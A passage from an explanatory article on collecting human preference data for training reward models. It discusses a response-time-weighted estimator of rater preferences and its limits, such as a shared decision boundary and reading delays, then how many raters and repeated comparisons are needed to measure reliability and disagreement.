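The method works only if the weights are exactly right. In the model, a rater with a given drift and boundary has independent choices and response times, and the average of z is tanh(bv). The weight must therefore average v / tanh(bv), so that the product of the two averages is v. Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth weighting function does this for every possible drift. Since the estimate is right on average for each rater, it's also right for any mixture of raters, and the developer doesn't need to know which rater made which choice.

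In the college grants example with b = 1, the 70% of raters who slightly prefer the answer without grant information have a drift of 0.5, and the other 30% have a drift of −2. The majority would take 0.92 units of time to choose on average and the minority 0.48, so the minority's choices would tend to get more weight. The estimated average drift would approach −0.25, so it would correctly favour the answer with the grant information, unlike the Bradley-Terry gap.

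However, response times don't separate all four worlds. Suppose a strong preference has a drift of 3, which makes a rater choose the preferred response 99.8% of the time. If the errors in world 1 come from noisy evidence, the average response time is 0.94 units there, 0.73 in world 2 and 0.33 in both world 3 and world 4. A quick choice suggests a strong preference at that moment, but not that the preference will last. If the errors come from skimming or misclicks instead, they may be very fast and get the largest weights.

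#### The common boundary

The developer doesn't know the boundary in advance, so Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses, whose frequency depends mainly on how much evidence raters need before they choose. The method assumes that all raters have the same boundary. If they don't, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the pool, so a few hasty raters can distort the result for everyone. Suppose careful raters have a boundary of 1 and the hastiest have 0.5. A careful rater's choice after 0.5 units of time should get a weight of 1, but would get only about 0.008. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observed group, such as people who used the same interface. This helps only if raters within a group are about equally cautious.

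#### Results on simulated and real choices

In simulations with a true boundary of 1.25, the response-time estimate kept getting more accurate as the sample grew, and it did only moderately worse than a version that was given the boundary. The Bradley-Terry estimate stopped improving because more choices could not remove the bias from heterogeneity. The simulated choices came from a drift-diffusion model, so the results show that the response-time estimator works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test those assumptions.

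The test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues first estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged them. They then tried to recover that average from a sample of the choices, with identities hidden. They compared only the direction of the estimates, meaning how much a delay mattered relative to the size of the reward. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry. This reduced the angle between the estimate and the target from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The improvement is small in absolute terms, and the problem had only two features, far fewer than a comparison of chatbot responses would need.

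#### Would reading time break the method?

Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so nobody can apply the method to them directly. Even if they did, the response times would include reading time. Echenique and colleagues show how to correct for a delay that is the same for everyone by estimating it together with the boundary and subtracting it from each response time. They leave delays that vary between people or pairs to future work.

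For chatbot responses, the delay varies a lot. Reading two 200-word responses takes 96 seconds at 250 words a minute and 120 seconds at 200. That 24-second difference could easily be larger than the time a rater spends deciding. Without a correction, slow readers and people who happened to get long responses would appear to have weak preferences.

The paper suggests adding length as another feature that affects the drift. This seems unlikely to solve the problem, because a change in drift pushes the rater towards one of the two responses, while reading time delays the choice whichever one they prefer. A developer could instead start timing when raters click to show they have finished reading, but many would already have made up their minds by then. The method looks more promising for short responses, or for images that people can take in at a glance. Reading time is also a problem for the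 response-time test for cyclical preferences.

### How many raters and repeats

A common way to choose the number of raters is the Spearman-Brown formula. If two people's ratings of the same item have a correlation of ρ, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creativity in drawing, applies the formula to an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings. The correlation between two people's creativity ratings was 0.39, so the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. *PainterBench* itself collects 12 ratings per drawing, which would give a reliability of 0.75 even if the correlation were only 0.2. However, the formula treats all differences between raters as error. If twelve people each judged a pair once, their choices would measure the pool's choice share more precisely, but could not show why they disagree.

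The usual calculations also go wrong when the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that most evaluations collect only three to five ratings per item and lack the identities needed to track raters across items. They simulated comparisons between a model that matched human ratings and one with 30% of its ratings changed at random, to find the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell the two apart.

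One simulation drew raters separately for each item, as though nobody's habits carried over from one item to the next. Others kept each person's ratings together. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping the ratings together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 when the measure was accuracy against the most common rating. For safety ratings of chatbot conversations, 1,000 ratings were enough with either method when the measure was the average error in the rating distribution, but keeping each person's ratings together raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100. With 100 raters per conversation, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations, which is too few to represent what people ask a chatbot.

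Pandita and colleagues recommend that developers consider using more raters per item, and earlier work by some of the same researchers recommended more than ten. This advice is about comparing two models, and the best number depends on the measure. For accuracy on the social media comments, one rating per comment was enough. Similarly, a reward model trained to predict the majority's choice may gain more from new prompts than from extra raters, but a developer who wants to know how opinions are split needs many raters on the same pairs.

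To identify the cause of disagreement, a developer also needs to repeat some of the comparisons. About 130 repeats, each by a different rater, give an 80% chance of telling 58% agreement from 70% at the usual 5% significance level. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 75 repeats, which is too few for this, but used them to justify dropping every "slightly better" judgement as unreliable. It trained and tested its reward model on only 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgements.

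Telling 58% from 100% is much easier, and a few dozen repeats would be plenty. For one class of similar pairs, a developer could therefore collect about 130 repeats in the same context and 30 in a new one. Those 160 extra labels would add 1.6% to a dataset of 10,000 comparisons.
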